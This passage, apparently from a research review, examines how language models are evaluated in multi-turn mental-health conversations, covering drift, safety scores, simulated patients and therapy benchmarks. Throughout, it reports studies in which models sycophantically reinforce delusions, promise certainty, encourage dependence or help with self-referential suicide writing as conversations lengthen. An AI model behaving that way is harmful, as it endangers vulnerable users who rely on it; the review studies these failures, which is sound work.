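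The MAGneT study could have run the missing experiment by training Llama3-8B on the original Psych8k, which consists of single questions and answers, and then testing it in live conversations. Instead, the study used the Psych8k prompt to generate full conversations and trained on those.

A similar question arises about therapy that lasts several sessions. *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (2025) compares a model trained on single sessions with one trained on series of sessions, using a simulated client who returns each time. The model trained on single sessions did better than some of the other models in the comparison, but not as well as the one trained on series. So training on single sessions seems to have been useful but insufficient preparation for therapy over several sessions.

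The closest test of the claim comes from general chat. Graf and colleagues further trained a version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on pairs of better and worse answers to single messages. They measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's, with and without earlier conversation.

| Olmo 3 7B | Single message | After earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 23.9% | 10.0% |
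| After training on single-message pairs | 42.8% | 37.4% |

The single-turn score rose by 18.9 points and the multi-turn score rose by 27.4, narrowing the gap between them from 13.9 points to 5.4. The gain carried over completely here, which is evidence against the claim that single-turn training can't improve later replies in a conversation.

But the conversations in this test lacked much of what makes therapy difficult. Each request made sense without the earlier messages, and the user had no aim for the whole conversation. GPT-4 had written all the earlier replies, so Olmo never had to deal with its own mistakes. A model could do well by writing a good final answer, which is close to what it had been trained to do.

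Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for therapy. Researchers would train one copy of a model on single counselling replies, leave another unchanged, and have both answer single messages and hold live sessions with the same clients. Raters would need to judge the sessions on agenda, progress and homework as well as warmth, because greater warmth alone could raise C without giving Lena her practice task.

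## Does a longer conversation lower the quality of replies?

Models usually score lower on longer conversations. Their replies may get worse as the conversation goes on, but a longer conversation also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model whose last reply is as good as its first can therefore still have a worse record over 20 replies than over ten.

### Accumulation and deterioration

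Suppose every reply has the same probability p of being acceptable, whatever happened before it. The chance that all n replies are acceptable is then pⁿ. If p is 0.99, a session of 10 replies has a 90% chance of containing no bad reply, and a session of 20 has an 82% chance. A longer session is therefore more likely to contain a bad reply even if the quality of replies stays constant. Replies deteriorate only if p falls as the conversation goes on.

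A single figure for the whole conversation can't separate the two, as three invented models show:

| Model | Reply 1 acceptable | Reply 20 acceptable | First 10 all acceptable | All 20 acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steady at 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| B: steady at 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 55% | 30% |
| C: starts at 99% and loses half a point per reply | 99% | 89.5% | 72% | 30% |

B and C are equally likely to produce 20 replies without a bad one, but only C gets worse as the conversation goes on. Scoring each reply separately would show this difference. Comparing results at ten and 20 replies would also show it, because if p stays constant, the chance of no bad reply in 20 is the square of the chance in ten. For B, 0.55² is 0.30, which matches its actual chance for 20 replies. For C, 0.72² is 0.52, well above its actual chance of 0.30.

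In practice, mistakes are rarely independent. If most of B's bad replies came in sessions with a few difficult clients, more than 30% of its sessions would have no bad replies.

When later replies score lower, the conversation's length may not be the cause. Choosing homework that suits a client is harder than asking about their mood, and it comes later in the session. Some conversations also run long because they are going badly. The best test would place the same client message at different points in a conversation and have raters score the replies without knowing which point each came from. To find out whether the model's own earlier replies are the problem, researchers would also have to compare them with an equally long history that someone else wrote.

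Earlier messages can also improve replies. By her tenth message, Lena has said that her last talk went fine and that Tom makes fun of her, so a model can use these details to suggest a better practice task than it could after her first message.

### MindEval at 40 turns

Pombal and colleagues repeated their MindEval test with 40 turns instead of 20, so the model gave 20 replies instead of ten. Scores fell considerably on all five criteria. The paper gives this result only as a bar chart, without the numbers, so it is hard to say exactly how large the fall was.

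They take it as a reason to doubt that models can perform consistently as the text grows. That may be right, but the judge scored each conversation only once, at the end, so flaws that accumulated over a longer conversation could also have lowered the scores, even if individual replies got no worse. Under the judge's guidelines, the highest marks require qualities that last the whole conversation, such as "perfect context tracking and memory throughout". One contradiction in reply 17 can lower a mark that the first ten replies had earned. A stock phrase that appears in four replies out of ten will appear in about eight out of 20, and the judge may give a lower score because of the added repetition.

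The longer format may also have extended some conversations past their natural end. MindEval's patients tend to accept suggestions quickly, and once a patient has agreed to a plan, a model that must write another ten replies may have little left to do except repeat itself. The patient is also a language model, so it may have become repetitive and given the tested model less to respond to.

Because the code and instructions are public, other researchers could check this by having a judge score each reply in the 40-turn conversations. More mistakes make a session worse for the client whatever the cause, but the cause determines what developers need to fix. They would need to reduce mistakes throughout the conversation if mistakes accumulate, or improve how the model handles long conversations if its replies deteriorate.

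Forty turns is also not very long. Pombal notes that real therapy extends over dozens or hundreds of turns.

### Longer conversations in MultiSenseEval

In *Reasoning Is Not All You Need*, Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which a person tries to understand their symptoms and a model offers a diagnosis. These are closer to medical consultations than to therapy sessions. The researchers generated 2,284 of them with a system called MedAgent and scored them with a set of measures called MultiSenseEval.

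MedAgent takes 181 mental-health cases from US medical exam questions and breaks them into individual facts. GPT-4o plays the patient, with a personality, a level of health knowledge, a reason for asking and a goal. When the other model asks a question, the system looks for matching facts in the case. If the question is about the patient's background and the case doesn't contain the answer, the patient says they aren't sure.

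The other model is OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason before answering. The system takes the conversation through five stages: building a relationship, gathering information, giving a diagnosis, deciding what to do, and responding to emotions. For each message, it drafts three candidates, discards any that repeat earlier replies, and sends one of the rest. If none are left, or if a stage has lasted five turns, the conversation moves to the next stage. MedAgent therefore adds a plan and a check for repetition, which a plain chat model doesn't have.

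Chandra and colleagues compared conversations in which R1 sent five messages with those in which it sent 10 to 15. In the longer conversations, R1 scored 12.83% lower on conveying the patient's risk of a condition and 6.71% lower on conveying how serious the condition was. Its accuracy in naming the exact diagnosis was 29.6% lower. For o1, scores were 4.8% lower on conveying risk and 7.99% lower on explaining the benefits of action.

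These seem to be relative changes. R1 named the exact diagnosis in 31.18% of all its conversations, so a relative fall of 29.6% would be about nine percentage points.

The preprint is inconsistent about which model had the longer conversations. Its text gives an average of 19.09 messages for R1 and 13.65 for o1, counting both parties, but its table reverses these figures. The table appears correct, because the per-stage averages add up to about 19 messages for o1 and about 14 for R1. The abstract of the 2026 conference version still reports that performance drops with more turns.

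If the table is right, R1 sent only about seven messages in an average conversation, so conversations in which it sent 10 to 15 were unusually long. Chandra and colleagues did not assign the lengths at random, so the difficulty of the case might explain both the length and the lower score. A confusing case might lead a model to ask more questions and also to get the diagnosis wrong.

The diagnosis result is especially hard to attribute to length, because the model gives its diagnosis in the third stage and what it writes in the last two stages can't affect it. The comparison between the models doesn't suggest that longer questioning does harm, either. The information-gathering stage averaged 7.64 messages with o1 and 3.88 with R1, but both models named the exact diagnosis equally often (31.09%), and o1 got the broad category right in 68.39% of conversations, compared with 64.36% for R1.

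Both models scored better in longer conversations on readability and on conversation flow, which measures whether they covered all the stages in a sensible order. A longer conversation gives a model more room to cover them all. The researchers gave each conversation one score per measure, so their results can't show whether the tenth message was worse than the fifth.

### A model that follows a human therapist

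In *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored individual replies using transcripts of 154 motivational interviewing sessions with human therapists. The sessions came from public videos of demonstrations, role plays and real counselling. At each of the 3,706 therapist turns, GPT-4o-mini read the session up to that point and wrote its own version of the therapist's reply.

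The researchers evaluated the model's replies in two ways. Cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, measured how close each reply was to the therapist's in meaning and wording, and averaged 0.29. An automated tool called DeepEval rated how well each reply fitted the context from 0 to 1, and its ratings averaged 0.72. The two measures were practically unrelated (rank correlation −0.01), so a reply could suit the conversation without resembling the therapist's.

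Teferra and colleagues then calculated a slope for each session, which shows whether the scores rose or fell as the session went on. The average slope was −0.0005 on both measures. Both 95% confidence intervals are entirely below zero (−0.00075 to −0.00023 for cosine similarity and −0.00084 to −0.00015 for DeepEval), so the average decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

The decline is also tiny. If the slope is the change per therapist turn, the DeepEval score fell by about 0.012 over an average session of about 24 therapist turns, while individual scores typically varied by about 0.31. Scores rose in more than a quarter of the sessions.

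The therapist's focus mattered more than the length of the conversation. Teferra and colleagues split the sessions in half by how closely each therapist message resembled the one before. DeepEval scores were 0.038 higher in the half with more similar messages, a difference about three times the estimated fall over a session.

Teferra and colleagues suggest that the decline may reflect topic drift or trouble with long texts. However, this test, like any that uses fixed transcripts, can't show a model drifting, because GPT-4o-mini never read its own earlier replies.

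The therapist's job also changes over a session. Where the two versions differed most, therapists were often clarifying something or closing the session, while the model offered more empathy and reflection and kept the conversation going. A model that does this throughout will resemble the therapist less near the end, even if its ability hasn't changed. This would be a serious fault for Lena, who needs her practice task at the end of the session.

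A second human therapist might also have differed more from the first towards the end of a session. The study didn't compare two therapists, so we can't tell how much of the decline is specific to the model. The results do suggest that a longer transcript alone did little to worsen GPT-4o-mini's replies, at least over sessions of this length.

### The same statement after 200 turns

The clearest evidence of deterioration comes from a July 2026 study of detecting suicidal thoughts, a narrower task than therapy. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, took 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not. They inserted the statements into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, at depths from 0 to 200 turns, counting both speakers. Forty-nine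 models and eight clinicians then judged whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts.

The same statements appear early and late, so harder material later in a session can't explain a drop. The models' F1 scores (here out of 1) declined in every model family as the conversation got longer. Larger and newer models did better, but they declined too. The clinicians averaged 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns.

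Still, eight of the nine proprietary models scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. A model can get worse and remain better than people at a particular task, so a developer needs to know both how much its score drops and what its final score is.

Kalinich and colleagues also tested 12 of the best models by placing the statement after up to 1,500 turns of different kinds of conversation. The content of the conversation explained the decline better than length alone, and scores fell most after adversarial text. In therapy transcripts, repeating the instructions restored most of the lost score, typically adding 0.12. This suggests that the models could still recognise suicidal thoughts, and it fits the idea that instructions influence models less as the text grows.

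These transcripts were also fixed in advance, and classifying a statement is much simpler than responding to it. The study shows that a long conversation can make a model worse at detecting something important, but not how often this happens in conversations the model itself has led.

Graf and colleagues' general-chat test also held the request constant, and there most models' answers were weaker after only a few earlier messages.

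### Getting lost in general tasks

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025), the best-known experiment on this subject, tested 15 models on tasks unrelated to mental health, such as writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents. In some runs, the model received the full task in one message, and in others it received the same information in pieces, one per message. Performance was on average 39% lower when the information came in pieces.

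Suppose someone wants to know how many tiles they need for a bathroom floor. The floor measures 3 by 2 metres, the tiles are half a metre square, and the bath covers 1.5 square metres. If all of this is in one message, the calculation is easy and the answer is 18. If the person first gives only the size of the floor, a model may assume a common tile size, leave out the bath and give a number. When the missing details arrive, it needs to start again, but it may adjust its first answer instead.

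Laban and colleagues found that when they split tasks across several messages, models tried to answer too early, made assumptions about what they hadn't been told, and then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. Performance in the models' best runs fell only a little, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. When the researchers put all the pieces back into one message as a list, most of the loss disappeared, so the way they had split up the tasks was not the main problem.

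The loss also appeared when the information was split between just two messages, so the 39% loss is poor evidence that replies get steadily worse as a conversation gets longer. It mostly measures the effect of a model answering before it has enough information.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), a reply to this work, disputes the cause. It argues that a partial message can mean several things, and a model fills the gaps with what users usually want, which may not be what this user wants. On this account, the models don't lack the ability to handle long conversations. When the paper adds a second model that turns the conversation so far into one explicit request before the first model answers, performance recovers substantially.

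The two explanations overlap, since a wrong guess about what someone wants is also an early assumption. If rewriting the conversation improves the replies, then the original conversation already contained the necessary information and the model used it badly. Making models larger might not fix this, because a more capable model would still be working from a vague message.

### Do tasks with one right answer tell us about therapy?

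Clients also reveal things in pieces. Lena reveals only gradually that she avoids presentations, sleeps badly before them, gave a talk that went well, and has a boss who humiliated her in public. If she mentions her sleep first and the model treats insomnia as the problem, it could make the same mistake as with the tiles.

MindEval found some sign of this. The psychologists who read its conversations noticed that models narrowed the subject too soon and seldom checked whether their interpretations were right. This is compatible with Baldo and colleagues' finding that newer models keep asking questions for too long, because a model can ask many questions about an explanation it settled on too early, as Lena's did when it moved from her sleep to her phone.

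The 39% drop may not carry over to therapy. Laban and colleagues could calculate it because every task had a complete version with an answer they could check. A client may not have a complete version of their problem in mind, and their aim may change for good reasons. Working out what the problem is can be a large part of therapy, so giving a model everything about Lena in one message would skip some of the work she came to do.

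A smaller version of the experiment would still show how much worse a model's suggestions are when it learns about a client gradually. Researchers could give one copy of the model a full written account of a client and have another copy learn the same facts over ten messages. Therapists would then judge the practice task each copy proposes, without knowing which copy wrote it. The results would reveal little about warmth or the alliance.

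### Drift can level off

Drift might also stop growing after a while. *Drift No More?* (2025) examined this in general tasks, including repeated rewriting of a text and simulated customer service. At each turn, the researchers compared a model's predictions for the next words with those of a reference model that kept to the goal, and treated a larger gap as more drift. The gap tended to settle at a stable level, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

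A simplified version of their mathematics shows how this can happen. Let d be the amount of drift, and suppose that each turn adds a fixed amount a but also corrects a share b of the drift already there:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + a − b·dₜ

If each turn adds an amount of drift a and corrects a fraction b of the existing drift, then with a = 2 and b = 0.25, drift goes from 0 to 2, 3.5 and about 4.6. It rises more slowly each turn and approaches 8, the level at which the correction would equal the drift added. In general, the limit is a/b, so a model that corrects itself more settles closer to the goal, while drift keeps growing if b is zero.

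This result suggests that a 40-turn session may not drift twice as far as a 20-turn one. But it comes from tasks with a clear goal, and a real client may pull a conversation further from its aim over days or weeks than a simulated user does in one sitting.

Drift can also hold steady at a bad level. Once Lena and the model are talking about her boss, each new reply may be about as far from the topic of presentations as the last. A graph of the drift would then be flat, but she would still be using up the time she needed to choose a practice task.

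## Do safe replies add up to a safe conversation?

A single reply to someone in crisis can do serious harm, so developers test their models heavily on messages about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published its models' scores on such tests for both single messages and conversations. The models answered nearly all of the single messages appropriately but did clearly worse in conversations.

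### Anthropic's scores

Anthropic reports results for Claude models up to Opus 4.5, which it launched in November 2025. In the single-message test, the model answers one message with no earlier conversation. The score below covers only messages that show clear risk.

The multi-turn test covers longer conversations in which the user gradually reveals more. To pass, a model has to do things like ask clarifying questions and offer sources of help without being overbearing. It also has to avoid refusing too much or revealing too much.

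In a third test, the model continues real conversations that an older Claude model began and sometimes handled badly. The new model processes the older model's replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction.

| Model | Single messages | Multi-turn conversations | Taking over an old conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
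| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The buildup of occasional bad replies could alone explain Opus 4.5's lower score in multi-turn conversations. If each reply has a 98.6% chance of being appropriate, the chance that ten in a row are appropriate is 0.986¹⁰, or 87%, almost exactly its multi-turn score. But the same calculation gives 88% for Sonnet 4.5 and 75% for Opus 4.1, well above their actual scores of 78% and 56%. To produce the actual scores this way, conversations would have to run about 19 or 20 replies for those two models but only 11 for Opus 4.5, although all three presumably faced the same scenarios.

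The rest of the gap may come from differences between the tests. The multi-turn scenarios vary in severity and urgency, and a model can fail them in ways that a single message can't reveal, such as mentioning a helpline so often that the person feels brushed off. These figures therefore can't show whether Claude's replies get worse as a conversation goes on.

A nearly perfect single-message score is a poor guide to how a model performs in conversation. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are practically tied on single messages but eight points apart in conversation. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the single-message score rose by 1.4 points and the multi-turn score by 30. Anthropic thinks this is partly because the newer models are better at acknowledging what a user believes without reinforcing it. The single-message score had almost no room left to rise. Both scores did rise, so these results aren't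 evidence that single-turn gains fail to carry over.

Opus 4.5 is good at correcting course when it takes over a conversation about suicide that has gone wrong, but much worse when the problem is too much agreement. Anthropic ran a similar test with old conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some may have needed no correction, because Anthropic did not select conversations for bad replies, but it still sees significant room for improvement. It attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised disagreeing with users, which it says users can find excessive.

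Scores for later Claude models are comparable with these only if Anthropic keeps the same scenarios and grader. If a stricter grader failed one in ten of the conversations that the old one passed, Opus 4.5's score would fall from 86% to 77% with no change in its replies. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding found that newer model judges gave lower scores to the same replies. Running the new grader on the old conversations would show how much of a change in scores comes from the grader.

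OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations. In September 2026 it released a test developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). The test covers everyday matters such as stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, because OpenAI thinks earlier evaluations concentrated too much on crises.

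Testers at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, described the same weakness after using chatbots as teenagers might. In a report quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, they wrote that models often gave appropriate, scripted replies in brief exchanges but that "performance degraded dramatically" in longer conversations.

### When the referral never comes

DistressBench is Scale AI's test of replies to messages about suicide and self-harm. Voss (2026) reports in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* that in about 35% of test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the user's distress but did not refer the user to help such as a suicide hotline. This happened most in multi-turn conversations, where the models tended to offer empathy instead.

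Omissions like this are hard to grade one reply at a time. If a model gives a helpline number in its first reply, it may be right to leave the number out of the second and listen. A grader who sees only the second reply can't tell this model from one that never mentions help. If the grader takes off points whenever the number is missing, a model scores best by repeating it in every reply, which few people in distress would want. The grader has to check the whole conversation, as with Lena's missing practice task.

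Risk can also become clear only gradually. The company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and evaluated six major models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. A model that responds only to a single alarming message may miss the risk, because the evidence is spread over several messages that each seem harmless.

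### What newer models still get wrong

The largest of these tests comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. The simulated users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The conversations contained over a million messages in total, an average of about 20 per conversation, including about ten replies from the model.

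Model judges checked each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

The newer models did much better. Transluce found that they almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users with human support more often. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. So a conversation does not have to become unsafe as it continues, at least over about ten replies.

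Many of the remaining failures happened when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested the user was writing about themselves. Transluce regards this as a grey area, and half of its 14 behaviours are exploratory ones of this kind. Its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting the distress behind such a request and go on helping (*Study*, 2026).

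Axios also reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply text it should have been wary of writing. A grader who checks only for a helpline would pass this reply. Mixed replies are an improvement on older models, which more often produced the harmful material without expressing concern, but they make a safety score depend heavily on which part of the reply the grader counts.

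*DelusionEval* (2026) is less encouraging about new models than Transluce's results. It reports that longer conversations substantially raise the rate of harmful replies and that larger or newer models do not consistently behave better. The two results may both be right, because the tests measure different behaviours and *DelusionEval* was designed around real episodes in which users came to harm, while Transluce used simulated users throughout. Transluce's range of 2% to 36% is also consistent with some new models doing badly.

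### How supportive replies can add up to harm

In all these examples, someone could at least point to a bad reply or a missing referral. The fault is harder to find when every reply seems kind. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether they could have caught something from a door handle, and the model reassures them. The relief is brief and makes them more likely to ask again. The model's sixth answer is no worse than its first, but by then the model is helping to maintain the habit that keeps them ill.

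Lena could get into a similar loop. If she says she might ask a colleague to give the presentation, a sympathetic model could tell her this is understandable. She would feel better at once, and avoiding the next presentation would be a little easier.

Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for such loops by creating 30 simulated users, each with one of five vulnerabilities and one of six intentions. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment (a strong fear of being abandoned). The intentions included getting the model to confirm a belief, approve something risky or play down symptoms. Each user had three conversations with each of nine models from 2024 and 2025, for a total of 810. *Nature Medicine* later published the study.

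Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and the conversations had at most ten replies, with a median of eight. A model judge scored each reply and each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, such as reinforcing harmful beliefs or encouraging dependence on the chatbot.

On average, replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. The conversations fell into four groups:

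- Some stayed at low risk throughout.
- In others, the risk rose gradually.
- In a third group, it rose soon after the first reply and stayed high.
- In the last group, it rose and then fell again.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall risk and Grok 4 the highest, and newer models were generally safer, except for Grok.

The rise could have happened without the models' judgment getting worse, because the simulated users were told to keep pressing for what they wanted, which may have made later messages harder to answer well. Claude's first place also deserves some caution. A journal reviewer noted in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that a Claude judge rated Claude's replies as less concerning than a GPT-5.2 judge did, although the two judges' scores correlated strongly overall (r = 0.9).

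The same reviewer made a more basic objection. In a loop, the model and the user influence each other, but scores would also rise if the model simply escalated whatever the user wrote. At the reviewer's suggestion, Weilnhammer and colleagues changed one message and observed what happened next.

They took the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour and was followed by at least one more exchange. In total, 518 conversations contained such a reply. Only two of these involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they left that model out. The other eight models accounted for 516, or 72% of their 720 conversations.

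In the first experiment, they rewrote the user message that came just before the concerning reply, making it calmer and more open to help. The models then wrote much less concerning replies. This shows that the models were responding to what the user wrote rather than escalating regardless of it.

In the second experiment, they left the user's message alone and replaced the concerning reply with a safer one. The conversation then continued from there, with the same model writing its own replies again. Those replies were less concerning than in the original version:

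| Reply after the replacement | Change in concern score (scale of 1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| 1st | −0.68 |
| 2nd | −0.74 |
| 3rd | −0.66 |
| 4th | −0.63 |
| 5th | −0.42 |

One safer reply therefore made the next five somewhat safer. The effect was small, less than one point on a ten-point scale, but the simulated user was still instructed to push towards the same end. A real person might calm down more, or might leave and ask another chatbot.

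The evidence for the other half of the loop, the reply's effect on the user, is weaker. After the safer reply, the simulated users pushed slightly less hard for what they wanted. Weilnhammer and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because a simulated user told to persist can't show how a real person would react.

They also had 27 doctors rate 375 exchanges. The doctors found most of the simulated users' messages realistic (4.14 out of 5 on average). The model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the doctors' ratings, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. As with MindEval's psychologists, matching the experts was not a high standard. The doctors also saw each message and reply without the rest of the conversation. Their ratings therefore support the judge's scores for single replies, but don't show whether the judge can recognise a harmful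 loop, which only becomes visible across several exchanges.

The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against using the results to estimate how often such problems occur in ordinary use, because the study deliberately put the models under pressure. Ten replies is also short for a study of loops. The reviewer pointed out that some users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot.

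### The same total, twice as fast

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, measured when a model first crosses a line, such as promising that nothing will go wrong, taking on the role of a therapist, or presenting itself as the patient's main support. They wrote 50 patient profiles with GPT-5.2, which also played the patients and judged the replies. DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 each talked to every patient for up to 20 replies, and the conversation ended as soon as the model crossed one of the lines set out in that patient's profile.

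In one version, the patients applied pressure by following a fixed plan that began with everyday worries and slowly became more demanding. In the other, they adapted to each reply and pressed wherever the model had started to give way.

| | Fixed plan | Adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the model crossed a line | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average reply at which it first did so | 9.21 | 4.64 |
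| Share of breaches that were promises of certainty | 56.5% | 48.5% |

The totals are almost identical, but the first breach came in about half the time under adaptive pressure. If the risk had been constant, at about 10% per reply, 88% of conversations would have contained a breach within 20 replies, and the first would have come at about reply 7 on average. The first breach came earlier than that under adaptive pressure and later with the fixed plan, which makes sense because the patients in the fixed plan began with harmless subjects.

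About half the breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling someone they would definitely be fine. These promises would do no harm in many conversations, but Cheng and colleagues treat them as a clinical problem because people with panic disorder or OCD may come to depend on them and become less able to tolerate uncertainty. The models rarely gave direct medical advice. Language that condoned self-harm was also less common than promises of certainty but is far more dangerous, so the overall breach rate mixes mild and severe failures.

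Cheng and colleagues conclude that single-turn tests can't establish whether a model will stay within its limits. This is plausible given their results, but they didn't test the three models on single messages for comparison. The totals were also high partly because the patients had up to 20 chances to get a breach and were trying to get one.

### Scoring the path of a conversation

These studies support scoring how a conversation develops as well as how it ends. Three invented conversations show what a single number can leave out. In each, a judge has rated the risk of every reply from 1 to 10.

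| Conversation | Risk of each reply | Average | Last reply | Highest | First reply at 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Gradual escalation | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4th |
| Recovery | 2, 6, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2nd |

All three conversations have the same average score. Judged by its last reply, the recovery looks safest, but the person received two risky replies early on and may have acted on them before the model corrected itself. The highest score is the same for the recovery and the escalation, so it can't distinguish them.

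The order matters partly because people can leave at any point. Someone who closes the app after three replies has seen nothing worse than a 3 in the escalating conversation, but has already seen a 6 and a 7 in the one that recovers. Cheng and colleagues note that people often turn to a chatbot briefly, at an emotional peak. A model that usually fails at the fifth reply would therefore endanger more people than one that usually fails at the fifteenth, even if both have the same breach rate after 20 replies.

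The path of a conversation also shows developers where to intervene. If a safer reply improves the next five, the best place to intervene is the first reply that encourages a harmful belief or promises too much. Developers can't identify that reply from a single score for the whole conversation. They also can't tell from that score whether a model tends to fail at the start, which calls for better first replies, or only after persistent pressure, which calls for training to hold a position.

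The path may add little for ranking models, though. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the average reply score had a correlation of 0.87 with the judge's score for the whole conversation. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is safer could score only the whole conversation. The path matters more when two models have similar overall scores, or when someone needs to know what to fix.

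Scoring every reply also doesn't help if the judge reads each one alone. A judge who sees only the sixth reassurance about the door handle will find it as harmless as the first, so the harm scores will stay low throughout the conversation. For most of their scores on single replies, Weilnhammer and colleagues' judge saw only the user's message and the reply to it, so the study may have missed some of the loops it was designed to find. A judge who also saw the earlier conversation could count the reassurances, but might mark down an ordinary reply because the ones before it were bad.

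## What changes when the patient is a real person?

In most live tests so far, a language model played the client. MindEval's simulated patients agreed too readily, and the simulated users in several safety tests had instructions to keep pressing for something harmful. Comparisons with human conversations show where simulated patients are unrealistic, and a few studies have tested counselling models on people.

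### How simulated patients differ from people

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with people in conversations about depression. The human conversations came from actors and crowdworkers, because privacy rules make real therapy transcripts hard to get. A simulator received each person's profile and talked to a model therapist for up to 16 patient messages. Seven models played the patients, each under two sets of instructions. Another model sorted every patient message by mood, and by whether the person was stuck on the problem, starting to reflect on it or showing a clear change.

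| Measure | People | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Stuck on the problem | More than 40% throughout the 16 messages | Most move on by about the third message |
| Neutral in mood | Roughly 30% to 50% at any point | Almost none after the first message |
| Change in mood | Mixed, with a modest rise in positive messages | Negative at first, increasingly positive by the fourth message |

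Larger models did not play patients more realistically. The simulator closest to people used Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the test, and gpt-oss-20b came closer than gpt-oss-120b under both sets of instructions. Hoang and colleagues suspect that stronger models write patients who are too coherent and self-aware. Twenty mental health professionals similarly found the less realistic patients overly polished and too quick to propose their own coping strategies.

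The exact figures may not apply to MindEval, which used a different simulated patient, Claude 4.5 Haiku, instructed to make one point at a time. But in MindEval's own comparison, simulated patients also gave fewer short, hesitant answers than people did.

In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked emotions through whole CBT sessions. They transcribed 76 sessions from public video sites, then matched 58 of them by client problem with synthetic sessions from the CACTUS dataset. Using a word list, they scored each word from −1 to 1 for how positive, how intense and how in control it sounds. They then averaged the scores over ten words at a time to plot an emotional arc for each speaker.

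The intensity of the language varied far more in the real sessions than in the synthetic ones. Synthetic clients also returned to their usual level faster than real clients after a swing towards positive or negative language, and this difference was statistically significant in all ten separate samples of synthetic sessions.

They also report that the arcs of real and synthetic clients were almost uncorrelated (0.014 for positivity), and count this against the synthetic clients. But two real clients' arcs were just as weakly correlated (0.015), so even a perfectly realistic client would probably score near zero. The higher correlation between synthetic clients' arcs (0.215) is more informative, because it shows that these clients were too uniform, like Hoang and colleagues' patients.

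### Ruptures

Simulated clients also rarely show ruptures, the term therapists use for strains in the alliance between client and therapist. In a rupture, the client may withdraw, for example by giving vague answers, or may confront the therapist. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ALLY, a simulator built to produce ruptures and let the counsellor repair them.

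One of its clients, Marcus, enjoys films but fears that someone will ask him to leave the cinema because he goes alone. The counsellor keeps asking for his exact thoughts and sensations, and Marcus answers, "I don't know. It's probably nothing." The counsellor then remarks that his answers have become shorter and asks how he has found the conversation. He says he felt pushed. The counsellor admits to continuing to ask after he said it was hard to picture, and they agree on a looser way to describe the fear.

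GPT-6 Luna generated 228 such sessions. The client has a hidden state that tracks the strain, and the counsellor has to notice the problem from the conversation alone. A model judge found a relational difficulty to rate in 124 of the 228 sessions, but in no more than 18 dialogues from any of five older synthetic datasets, which contributed 150 to 228 dialogues each. Since Chai and colleagues designed ALLY to cause ruptures, we can't use the 124 to estimate how common ruptures are in therapy. But the older datasets clearly offer very little practice in handling them.

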